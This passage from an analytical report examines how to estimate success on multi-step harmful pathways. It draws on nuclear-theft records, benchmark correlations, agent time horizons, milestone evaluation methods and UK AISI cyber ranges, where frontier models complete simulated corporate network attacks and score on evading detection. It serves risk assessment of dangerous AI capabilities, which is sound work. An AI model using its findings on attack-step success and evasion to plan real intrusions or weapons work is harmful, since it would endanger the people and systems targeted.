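No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn's article. The table shows how likely twenty years without an attack would be at different levels of constant yearly risk. The highest level, 10 percent, comes from an illustration by NDU Press (2018), in which it makes an attack almost certain within 50 years. The last row combines Mueller's one-in-a-million estimate with Bunn's rate of attempts.

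| Yearly risk | Chance of no attack in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 12% |
| 3.4 percent (Bunn) | 50% |
| 0.34 percent (ten times below Bunn) | 93% |
| About 1 in 1.7 million (Mueller) | over 99.99% |

The years without an attack are evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year. They are only twice as likely under Mueller's estimate as under Bunn's, so someone who thought the two equally plausible in 2006 would now give Mueller's a probability of about two thirds. They are almost equally likely under the estimates in the last two rows, though these differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. Governments have also spent billions of dollars on nuclear security since 2006, so the risk may have started near Bunn's figure and fallen.

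Single steps leave more evidence. When Bunn wrote, the International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded 18 confirmed seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium. None of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer, which suggests that finding one is a serious obstacle. But Bunn warned that thieves with real buyers may be the ones who don't get caught. Even a complete record of thefts wouldn't show whether the groups most able to get the material are also the most able to build a bomb, and the answer could change the whole-pathway estimate by a large factor.

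## How strongly AI capabilities correlate across tasks

AI models are easier to study than terrorist groups because researchers can give many models the same tests and run one model on the same task many times. The results are evidence about all three reasons why steps succeed together (skill, difficulty and luck), but a figure for one reason can't be used for another.

### One general factor across models

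Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. The research institute Epoch AI compared scores on a range of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

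Researchers use *factor analysis* to find out whether a few hidden abilities could explain such correlations. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have a variance of 1. In the simplest version,

score = loading × general ability + remainder

Each benchmark has its own loading on general ability, and the rest of each score is unrelated across benchmarks. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and general ability explains 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variance in the first. If one factor can't reproduce the observed correlations, the researcher adds more, one at a time. A common stopping rule, *parallel analysis*, keeps only factors larger than those that appear in random data of the same size.

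According to the literature review in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They also found a general factor that correlated with model size at about 0.6. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a few components of models' benchmark scores to predict performance on other tasks, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

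Zhu's own study covers newer models, using July 2026 scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79 percent of the total variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar 75 percent for 156 models, but it took its scores from the same leaderboard, so it isn't independent confirmation.

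Other estimates range from about half to 90 percent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found the highest, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70 percent, with signs of two further factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the lowest, using a wider mix of tests that included video questions and a factory-building game. An attack pathway might also need an unusual mix of abilities, so figures from narrow sets of academic tests are probably too high for it.

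Release dates inflate these figures too. A 2019 model will lose to a 2025 model on almost any test, so a sample that contains both will show a high correlation. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the sample was too small to establish that the fall was real. Zhu also cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier study of open models in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between test scores from 0.64 to 0.48. A developer comparing a new model with its contemporaries should expect correlations closer to these adjusted figures.

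The number of independent models is also smaller than it looks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard for open models and warned that many are variants of a few base models. Treating these variants as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest model families.

### What stays specific to a domain or developer

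A single general factor does not explain all the variation in scores. Hardy and colleagues best described their data with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Differences between the contributors who submitted models explained about 9 percent of the variation in scores, roughly twice as much as differences in architecture, presumably because contributors train and tune models differently. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that scores on two tests of expert knowledge remained correlated after the general factor was removed. Success on two pathway steps that need the same specialist knowledge could be correlated in the same way.

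The second component in Epoch AI's analysis distinguishes models by developer. Anthropic's Claude models tend to be better at agentic tasks than their general ability would predict, and worse at vision and mathematics. The component is only just distinguishable from noise, but Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence about why scores rise together. They could do so because one underlying ability governs performance on every task, which Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, or because developers work on many separate abilities at once, which it calls a "contingent" world.

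Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for a step that nobody has tested. In a deep world, high scores on the tested steps are good evidence that the model could also do the untested one, whereas in a contingent world, whether it could depends on whether the developer happened to train for that step. For example, a developer that removed dangerous biology from the training data might produce a model that is strong at every general step but weak at the specialist one.

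Benchmark scores can contain useful information beyond a strong general factor. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis kept only one factor, and the average of a model's other scores predicted 77 percent of the variance in a held-out benchmark of economically valuable work. Using three factors raised this to 81 percent. The improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so it is modest evidence of abilities beyond the general one.

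*Item-response models* apply the same idea in a form better suited to a pathway. They place each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale, and the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related method for whole benchmarks, and Epoch AI bases its index of general capability on that method. An analyst could use such an index as the skill node in a Bayesian network.

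The correlation between capabilities is most useful for forecasting the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the model's success rate at each of five steps is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The expected pathway success is 0.17 if the five rates are independent and 0.31 if they are always the same. If the correlation between the rates is 0.75, as in the benchmark studies, it is about 0.27.

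Once evaluators have tested the model at every step, they no longer need the correlation across models to estimate its success rates. That correlation also doesn't show whether the model tends to fail at different steps on the same attempts. Suppose ten models have success rates of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each is equally good at two steps. The correlation across models is perfect, yet each model's results at the two steps could be independent, in which case multiplying its scores would be correct. If all ten models instead scored 0.6 at both steps, their scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no correlation across models to measure. Each model might still fail at both steps on the same 40 targets out of 100.

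### A constant rate of failure

Evidence about a single model comes mainly from tasks of different lengths. The nonprofit METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and compared how long they take skilled people with how often AI agents complete them. METR summarizes each agent by its *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

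The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple rule roughly fits these results. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has got. If h is its 50 percent horizon and t is the human time of the task, then

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

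If this were right for every task, the product rule would be exact, because failures in different parts of a task would be independent. An analyst could treat an hour's work as one step or as six ten-minute steps and get the same answer. Ord suggested that agents behave this way because failing any of a long task's many subtasks can end the attempt, and because agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

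The rule predicts that the time horizon at 80 percent success is 0.32 times the horizon at 50 percent, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across all models, however, METR found that 80 percent horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, while a constant rate implies about one-third. Ord had compared the curves by eye and asked for a formal test.

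In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37. The table shows the effect for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

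| Human time of the task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 hours | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Multiplying four one-hour success rates gives 0.06 in either case. If k is 0.6, that is about three times too low for a four-hour task. Multiplying sixteen 15-minute rates of 0.74 instead gives less than 0.01, which is about 25 times too low.

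The data are not enough to determine how reliable agents are on very short tasks. METR's S-shaped curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but their estimates of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of about 20. An analyst who needs the success rate of a very easy step should measure it directly.

### Falling rates from mixed tasks

A falling failure rate doesn't have to mean that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. For example, an agent might have a 5 percent chance of failing each hour on easy tasks and a 50 percent chance on hard ones, with equal numbers of each.

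| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour | Fourth hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks among those still going | 50% | 66% | 78% | 87% |
| Average failure rate | 28% | 21% | 15% | 11% |

Each task's failure rate is constant over time, but the average falls because the hard tasks drop out first, as weaker actors do on a long pathway. Multiplying average hourly success rates therefore gives too low an estimate only for a mixed set of targets. If the failure rate fell within each task, the estimate would be too low even for a single target.

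Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and showed that repeated runs are enough under some assumptions. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of an equally hard two-hour task succeeds. If the failure rate falls during a task, the second hour of a long run is less likely to fail than a fresh first hour, so the two short runs match one run of an equally hard task longer than two hours. If the rate rises, they match one run of a task shorter than two hours.

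For the most capable models in METR's data, the typical match was with tasks only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Zhao found no clear case of a rate that falls within tasks. For the five most capable models in METR's earlier data, the test gave evidence against a falling rate. The newer data are less clear, since the test gave no firm result for any of ten such models when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

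The test assumes that runs are independent for a given task and that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Even a firm result could mean that agents fail at a rising rate as errors build up, or that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. In the second case, agents would solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never, whatever their length.

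Experiments that lengthen the same kind of task avoid part of this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models this way and found that success fell roughly as it would if every step had the same chance of failing. *Beyond pass@1* reports a faster decline than that in 23,392 runs. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8 percent of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have completed 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22 percent. The average over all ten models fell more slowly, from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, where the same calculation gives about 34 percent. It then rose slightly on the longest tasks. Averaging over models of unequal ability accounts for some of the gap between 50.5 and 34 percent.

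### Running the same task again

Repeated runs also show how much results depend on the task rather than on luck. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call it "certainly wrong" to assume that all results are independent given how long the task takes humans, and they add a term for the correlation between one model's runs at the same task. Zhao notes their finding that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of METR's sets, compared with about 60 percent expected under independence.

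A useful measure is the correlation between two runs of the same task, across all tasks in a test. It is 0 if every task has the same chance of success, and 1 if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Counts in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), *cua-speedrun* (2026) and *ORAgentBench* (2026) imply the following values.

| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Results | Correlation between two runs |
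|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding agent, 128 tasks | 8 | 83 never solved, 10 always | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 computer-use tasks | 5 | 5 never solved, 40 always | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 107 planning and optimization tasks | 3 | 60 never solved, 14 always | 0.43 to 0.54 |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests checking for such dependence by comparing the share of tasks a model solves on every run with the share expected if runs were independent. The small coding agent succeeded in 19.5 percent of its runs. It solved 8 percent of tasks on all eight runs, compared with about two in a million expected if every task had that same chance of success and runs were independent.

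These correlations depend on the choice of tasks. A test that mixes trivial and impossible tasks would give a value near 1, and a test of tasks at the edge of the model's ability would give a much lower value. The correlations are also between repeated attempts at the same task, whereas an attacker has to get through different steps against one target.

However, the correlations between repeated runs do limit how strongly shared difficulty alone can make results at two steps correlate. If r₁ and r₂ are these correlations at the two steps, measured over the same targets, the limit is √(r₁ × r₂). Difficulty can link the steps only through differences between targets, and r₁ and r₂ measure how much of the variation in results comes from those differences. Values of 0.43 and 0.83, for example, would allow a correlation of at most 0.60. Chance events that affect a whole run, such as misreading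 the instructions, could raise the correlation further.

### Different models, same mistakes

An attacker can also switch models when one fails. This helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent, because models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard (33 percent expected by chance) and 42 percent of the time on another (13 percent expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

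This measure looks only at questions that both models got wrong, so it shows that they share misconceptions but not how often they fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides some evidence on that. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 70 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95 percent of the time.

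At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so someone who could recognize a correct answer would gain a lot from trying them all. Several models can serve as backups, despite their shared errors, at a step where success is obvious, such as getting into a computer, but if a mistake stays hidden until later, the attacker can't tell which answer is right. Some shared failures may come from faulty questions or wrong answer keys, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

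### What an analyst could defend

A correlation between 0.5 and 0.8 is defensible for two benchmark scores across contemporary AI models. The lower end is close to the size-adjusted figure for open models, and the upper end is close to Zhu's unadjusted figure. The three tests above support a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for two runs of one model on the same task.

None of these studies measures the correlation that matters most for a tested model, the one between its results at different steps against the same target. If real targets resemble the tasks in those tests, shared difficulty could produce a correlation anywhere from 0 to about 0.8. The correlation could also be negative if targets that are strong at one step are weak at another. The table shows how positive correlations would affect the chance of completing a five-step pathway with a score of 0.7 at each step. It assumes that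 each target is equally hard at every step and that success rates across targets follow a Beta distribution.

| Correlation between any two steps | Pathway success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 |

An analyst who has only the five scores should report this whole range, because no measurement justifies choosing one row. Evidence from software tasks can't narrow the range much for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in some areas, how long a task takes people predicted AI success too weakly for a time horizon to be meaningful, so a failure rate per minute means little there too.

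Laboratory work is even less like these benchmarks. A model with high general ability may give better advice at every stage, but the person following it also needs steady hands, suitable equipment and the experience to notice when a culture looks wrong. No study of AI benchmarks measures how strongly these factors vary together. The trial by Hong and colleagues followed the same people through several laboratory tasks, so its individual records could provide a first estimate, though a very rough one because only nine people completed all three core tasks.

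## Tests that measured both the steps and the whole

A few studies scored both separate steps and complete attempts, so predictions based on the step scores can be compared with the results of the complete attempts. The study with the most runs used harmless puzzles and AI models from 2024. The tests closest to real harm had only about ten runs per model, or, in the case of the laboratory trial, only nine full successes.

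### The milestone method

Running a whole task is a poor way to measure success when success is rare. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, 100 full runs have a 37 percent chance of producing no successes. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *milestone method* for such cases. Evaluators divide the task into subtasks in a fixed order, start the model at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates.

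Multiplying the pass rates for each milestone gives a more precise estimate than running the whole task. Suppose a task has two milestones and the model passes each 10 percent of the time, for an overall success rate of 1 percent. An estimate from 100 full runs has a typical error of 1 percentage point, as large as the success rate itself. With 100 trials of each milestone, the typical error falls to about 0.4 points.

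In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked whether the estimates were also correct. They gave GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as debugging a program and then using its output in a calculation. They ran each full task 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times. They started each later milestone from a randomly chosen run in which the model had passed the previous one, whereas Phuong and colleagues had started from a solution written by a person.

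They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the model gave the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. Here are five of the tasks and the average for all ten:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Actual rate, strict grading | Actual rate, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a program | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
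| Scavenger hunt through files | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Volume of freon | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Food sales | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Repeated doubling | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average of all ten | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Under strict grading, the actual rate fell outside the estimate's confidence interval on only one task. That result is weak evidence of an error in the estimate, because it depends on one success in 100 runs.

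The chain rule explains the close agreement. A trial that continues from a successful run measures a conditional step probability, including the effect of any flawed work carried forward. Each estimate also covered one model on one task, so neither skill nor difficulty varied. The experiment supports multiplying conditional probabilities, but it didn't test multiplying average scores from many targets or using trials that start from a person's clean solution. Such trials can hide the effect of the model's earlier mistakes.

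### Successes by another route

Under outcome grading, the milestone estimates were too low. The actual success rate was above the confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks. For two of those, the excess was less than 2 percentage points, which chance could explain, but the estimate for the scavenger hunt was half the actual rate.

The estimates were 14 points too low on average. About 12 of those points came from runs in which the model reached the right final answer without passing every milestone, and about 2 came from multiplying the milestone scores. Most of the error therefore came from defining the pathway as one that requires every milestone.

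A fixed list of milestones leaves out successes that happen in a different order or by a different method. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where a developer could reasonably fix any of several faults first. An agent might also give a wrong intermediate answer and correct it later. In a fault tree, these possibilities would appear as OR gates, but the milestone method has only a single AND gate. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, so they expect larger errors on more open-ended work.

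An attacker also doesn't have to follow the listed steps to reach the goal. Even with perfect conditional probabilities, multiplying along one list of steps gives only the chance of success by that method. The chance of success by at least one method is the same or higher, so evaluators could present the result as a minimum for the whole goal rather than as a best estimate.

### Estimating rare successes

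Phuong and colleagues used another method for tasks with a milestone that the model never passes. At each step, the model proposes several actions, ranked by how likely it is to produce them, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

Even when the expert accepts the model's first choice, this factor is only one half, so eight easy steps in a row give an estimate of at most 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent. Højmark and colleagues got that estimate for the repeated doubling task, which the model completed 96 percent of the time. Across the ten tasks, the average estimate was 3 percent, while the actual average was 58 percent. Adding a trivial step halves the estimate, which is the same flaw found in a forecast that assigns one half to every stage.

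Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from the study of rare events in engineering and physics. The milestone method already resembles one of these, *subset simulation*, which engineers use to estimate the chance of a rare failure by dividing it into a series of more likely events. They also suggest *weighted ensemble sampling*, which copies runs based on signs of progress without requiring every run to follow the same route.

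For example, evaluators might start 100 runs and give each a weight of 0.01. After an hour, ten runs look promising. The evaluators replace each of these with ten copies, and each copy gets a weight of 0.001. If 20 copies eventually succeed and none of the other 90 runs do, the estimated success rate is 20 × 0.001, or 2 percent. If one of the unpromising runs had succeeded by an unexpected route, it would have added 1 percentage point. A poor measure of progress makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

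Højmark and colleagues proposed these methods without testing them on AI agents. Copies of one run share its early history, so ten successes from one lucky start are much weaker evidence than ten from separate starts. Evaluators also have to save and restore everything the agent has changed, which is feasible in a simulated computer network but impossible for people working in a laboratory.

### A 32-step network attack

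The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, is a much longer test. AISI describes the network as having about 20 machines in four sections, and estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the April results, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, completed an average of 16 steps and finished the attack in none of its 10 runs.

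Steps that a run never reached should not be counted as failures at those steps, so 22 steps out of 32 does not mean a 69 percent success rate per step. That rate would give a completion rate of about six in a million, or (22/32)^32, which is far below the three completions in ten runs.

A better calculation assumes a strict sequence in which every step has the same conditional probability p. The average number of steps completed is then

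p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

The average number of steps is 22 when p is about 0.976, and the chance of finishing is then p³², or about 46 percent. For an average of 16 steps, p is about 0.953 and the chance of finishing is about 22 percent.

| | Early Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 22 | 16 |
| Predicted completion rate | 46% | 22% |
| Actual completions | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
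| Predicted average steps in unfinished runs | 13 | 12 |
| Actual average steps in unfinished runs | about 18 | 16 |

Both models finished less often than the equal-step calculation predicts, and their unfinished runs got further than it predicts. Some especially hard later steps could explain both results. In an extreme case, every Mythos run would complete the first 18 steps, 30 percent would pass the next one, and those runs would complete all the rest. The average would then be about 22 steps and the completion rate 30 percent, in line with the results, and the weakest-link rule would predict that completion rate exactly.

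The evidence for a bottleneck is weak, though. If the true completion rate were 46 percent, ten runs would produce three or fewer completions about a quarter of the time. If it were 22 percent, ten runs would produce none about 9 percent of the time. The chance of so few completions across both models is about 5 percent. The averages are uncertain too. Under the equal-step model, an average from ten runs is typically off by almost four steps, and averages of 18 and 26 steps would predict completion rates of about 29 and 66 percent.

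The computing budget could also explain the shortfall. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress then. A run that used many tokens on the early steps would have fewer left for the late ones, even if none of the late steps was unusually hard. Results for each run would help distinguish the two explanations. Many runs getting stuck at the same step would suggest a bottleneck, while runs stopping at different steps and still making progress would suggest that the budget was too small.

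The calculation also assumes that the steps are strictly sequential. If a model could attempt all 32 in any order, with independent results, and completed an average of 22, its predicted chance of completing them all would again be six in a million. Real networks are probably between these extremes, since an intruder has to get into a section before exploring it but may be able to do some things there in any order. Without assumptions about order or independence, an average of 22 is compatible with any completion rate from 0, if every run completes exactly 22 steps, to 69 percent, if every run completes either all the steps or none.

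### Why the number of steps is a poor guide

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) says it has seven steps. The early version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish it, even though it had finished the 32-step range. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before that equipment. A full run can't measure ability at steps the model never reaches. To measure those steps, evaluators would have to start some runs past the obstacle, as in the milestone method.

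AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps in The Last Ones were equally difficult, a 60 percent completion rate would imply a success rate of 98.4 percent per step. At that rate, the model would complete the seven steps in Cooling Tower 89 percent of the time, and the chance of three or fewer successes in ten attempts would be less than one in 10,000. The steps in Cooling Tower must therefore be harder on average, so evaluators can't measure a success rate per step on one network and apply it to another just by counting steps.

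### High scores on single tasks

Scores on separate cyber tasks have not reliably predicted results on the ranges. On every attempt, the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks, each estimated to take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under a tight token limit, and the sixth every time without the limit. Multiplying these scores would predict almost certain success, but the newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones 60 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 30 percent. The single tasks mostly test finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system, whereas on a range the model also has to keep track of many machines and decide what to do next.

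Easy tasks are even less informative. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* puts the early Mythos Preview in the same top group as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on AISI's two easiest levels, although only Mythos could finish the range. Harder tasks separated the models better. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives expert-level scores of 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. One could have guessed from those scores which model would do better on the range, but not that Mythos Preview's completion rate would be 3 in 10 and GPT-5.4's 0 in 10.

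Single-task scores can still help rank models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was well behind the newest leading models both at developing exploits and on The Last Ones.

The largest mismatch comes from Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, which is a better-protected network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

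The older model's single-task scores gave little warning of such a gap. Irregular had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on separate challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these average success rates:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

If these were the three steps of a pathway, the product rule would give 41 percent for Sol and 52 percent for Astra, and the weakest-link rule would give 51 and 52 percent. Neither rule predicts that Sol would fail every time and Astra would succeed every time. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, so evasion may have mattered less there. Leaving evasion out raises the product to 80 percent for Sol and 100 percent for Astra, which makes Sol's failure more surprising.

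Irregular's challenges may have been too easy. A model can pass 94 percent of moderately hard tasks and still fail every task at the level a protected network requires. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Astra models had to develop new techniques and build or repair their own tools, something AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. A component score for a pathway needs to come from tasks as hard as the real step.

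Zero Energy also had no planned route through it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models found attack paths it hadn't intentionally placed there, so nobody could have listed the steps in advance and multiplied their probabilities. A setup error also gave the models access to protected internal systems from the start, so the perfect results apply to a shorter attack than AISI intended. Succeeding in all 12 runs is also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent.

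### What the laboratory trial predicted

The trial by Hong and colleagues allows the same kind of comparison for people. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, using a harmless virus. Four people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) and five in the group without it (6.6 percent) completed all three.

To choose the size of the trial, the researchers had predicted these rates from guesses about each task. For people without AI, they assumed success rates of 53, 58.5 and 42 percent, which multiply to 13 percent. They then assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, which raised the prediction to 18.8 percent. The same method gave 40.4 percent for people with AI.

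Both predictions were far too high, mainly because the step estimates were wrong. Without AI, only about 18 percent succeeded at cloning and 12 percent at virus production, so a completion rate of 18.8 percent was impossible.

Multiplying the measured rates, by contrast, gives predictions that are too low. It predicts that 2.0 percent of people with AI and 1.2 percent of people without it would complete all three tasks. Part of this error comes from counting cell-culture failures twice. Multiplying only the cloning and virus-production rates avoids that and raises the predictions to 2.8 and 2.2 percent.

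| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 |
| Succeeded at cloning | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 |
| Succeeded at virus production | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 |
| Completed all three, if cloning and virus production were independent | 2.2 people | 1.7 people |
| Completed all three | 4 people | 5 people |

Nine people completed the sequence, compared with about four expected if success at each step were independent. Some of the difference could come from people who dropped out and therefore failed every step. But even among the 128 who attended regularly, independence would give only 4.4 expected full successes and about a 1 percent chance of nine or more. People who succeeded at cloning therefore seem to have been more likely to succeed at virus production, perhaps because they were more skilled or more persistent. Among regular attenders, the correlation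 between success at the two tasks was about 0.16 with AI and 0.33 without. Both figures are rough, but they directly measure dependence between steps for the same people, which the benchmark studies can't do.

### Why a gain at each task may not compound

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included pipetting and measuring RNA. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a new task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a moderate decrease.

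The researchers' own model estimated that AI makes people 1.32 times as likely to complete the whole three-task sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the ratio of 1.42 would instead suggest that AI makes them almost three times as likely to complete it. Cubing the ends of that ratio's interval gives a range from 0.4 to 18, which makes an already uncertain estimate almost useless.

The 1.42 figure is a prediction for a hypothetical task. In the three real tasks, the ratio of success with AI to success without it was 1.25 for cell culture, 0.85 for cloning and 1.54 for virus production. Multiplying these gives 1.6, but this again counts cell culture twice, because more successes there allowed more people to attempt virus production. Multiplying only the cloning and virus-production ratios gives 1.3, close to the model's estimate for the sequence.

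Even 1.3 may be too high if AI mostly helped weaker participants, who were more likely to fail at the other task. Cloning was a likely place to fail because participants struggled to get accurate help with it, and AI models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

Too few people completed the full task to show which estimate is right. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two of the five people who finished without AI had failed, the ratio would have been 1.32 in favour of AI, the same as the model's estimate. If AI raises the completion rate from 6.6 percent by a factor of 1.32, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect with the one-sided test Hong and colleagues used.

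Researchers could learn more from a smaller study by making success less rare, for example by giving people more time. They could also publish how many people passed each combination of tasks. Those counts would give the conditional probabilities directly and show whether the people who passed a step because of AI went on to pass the next one.

### Predicted and observed success

The table compares the predictions with the actual results. It also includes the result from *APIFlow-Bench*, the workflow study whose graders skipped some checks on long chains. The two rows for Zero Energy use Irregular's scores for network attack and for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

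| Test | Basis of the prediction | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agent tasks, every milestone enforced | Conditional milestone scores, multiplied | 44% | 46% |
| Ten agent tasks, only the outcome counted | Conditional milestone scores, multiplied | 44% | 58% |
| Ten agent tasks, only the outcome counted | Amount of expert help | 3% | 58% |
| *APIFlow-Bench*, 20 segments | Average segment score, multiplied | 35% | 72.7% |
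| The Last Ones, early Mythos Preview | Average of 22 steps, equal steps in sequence | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 steps, equal steps in sequence | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos Preview | Success rate per step on The Last Ones | 89% | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol | Two single-task scores, multiplied | 80% | None |
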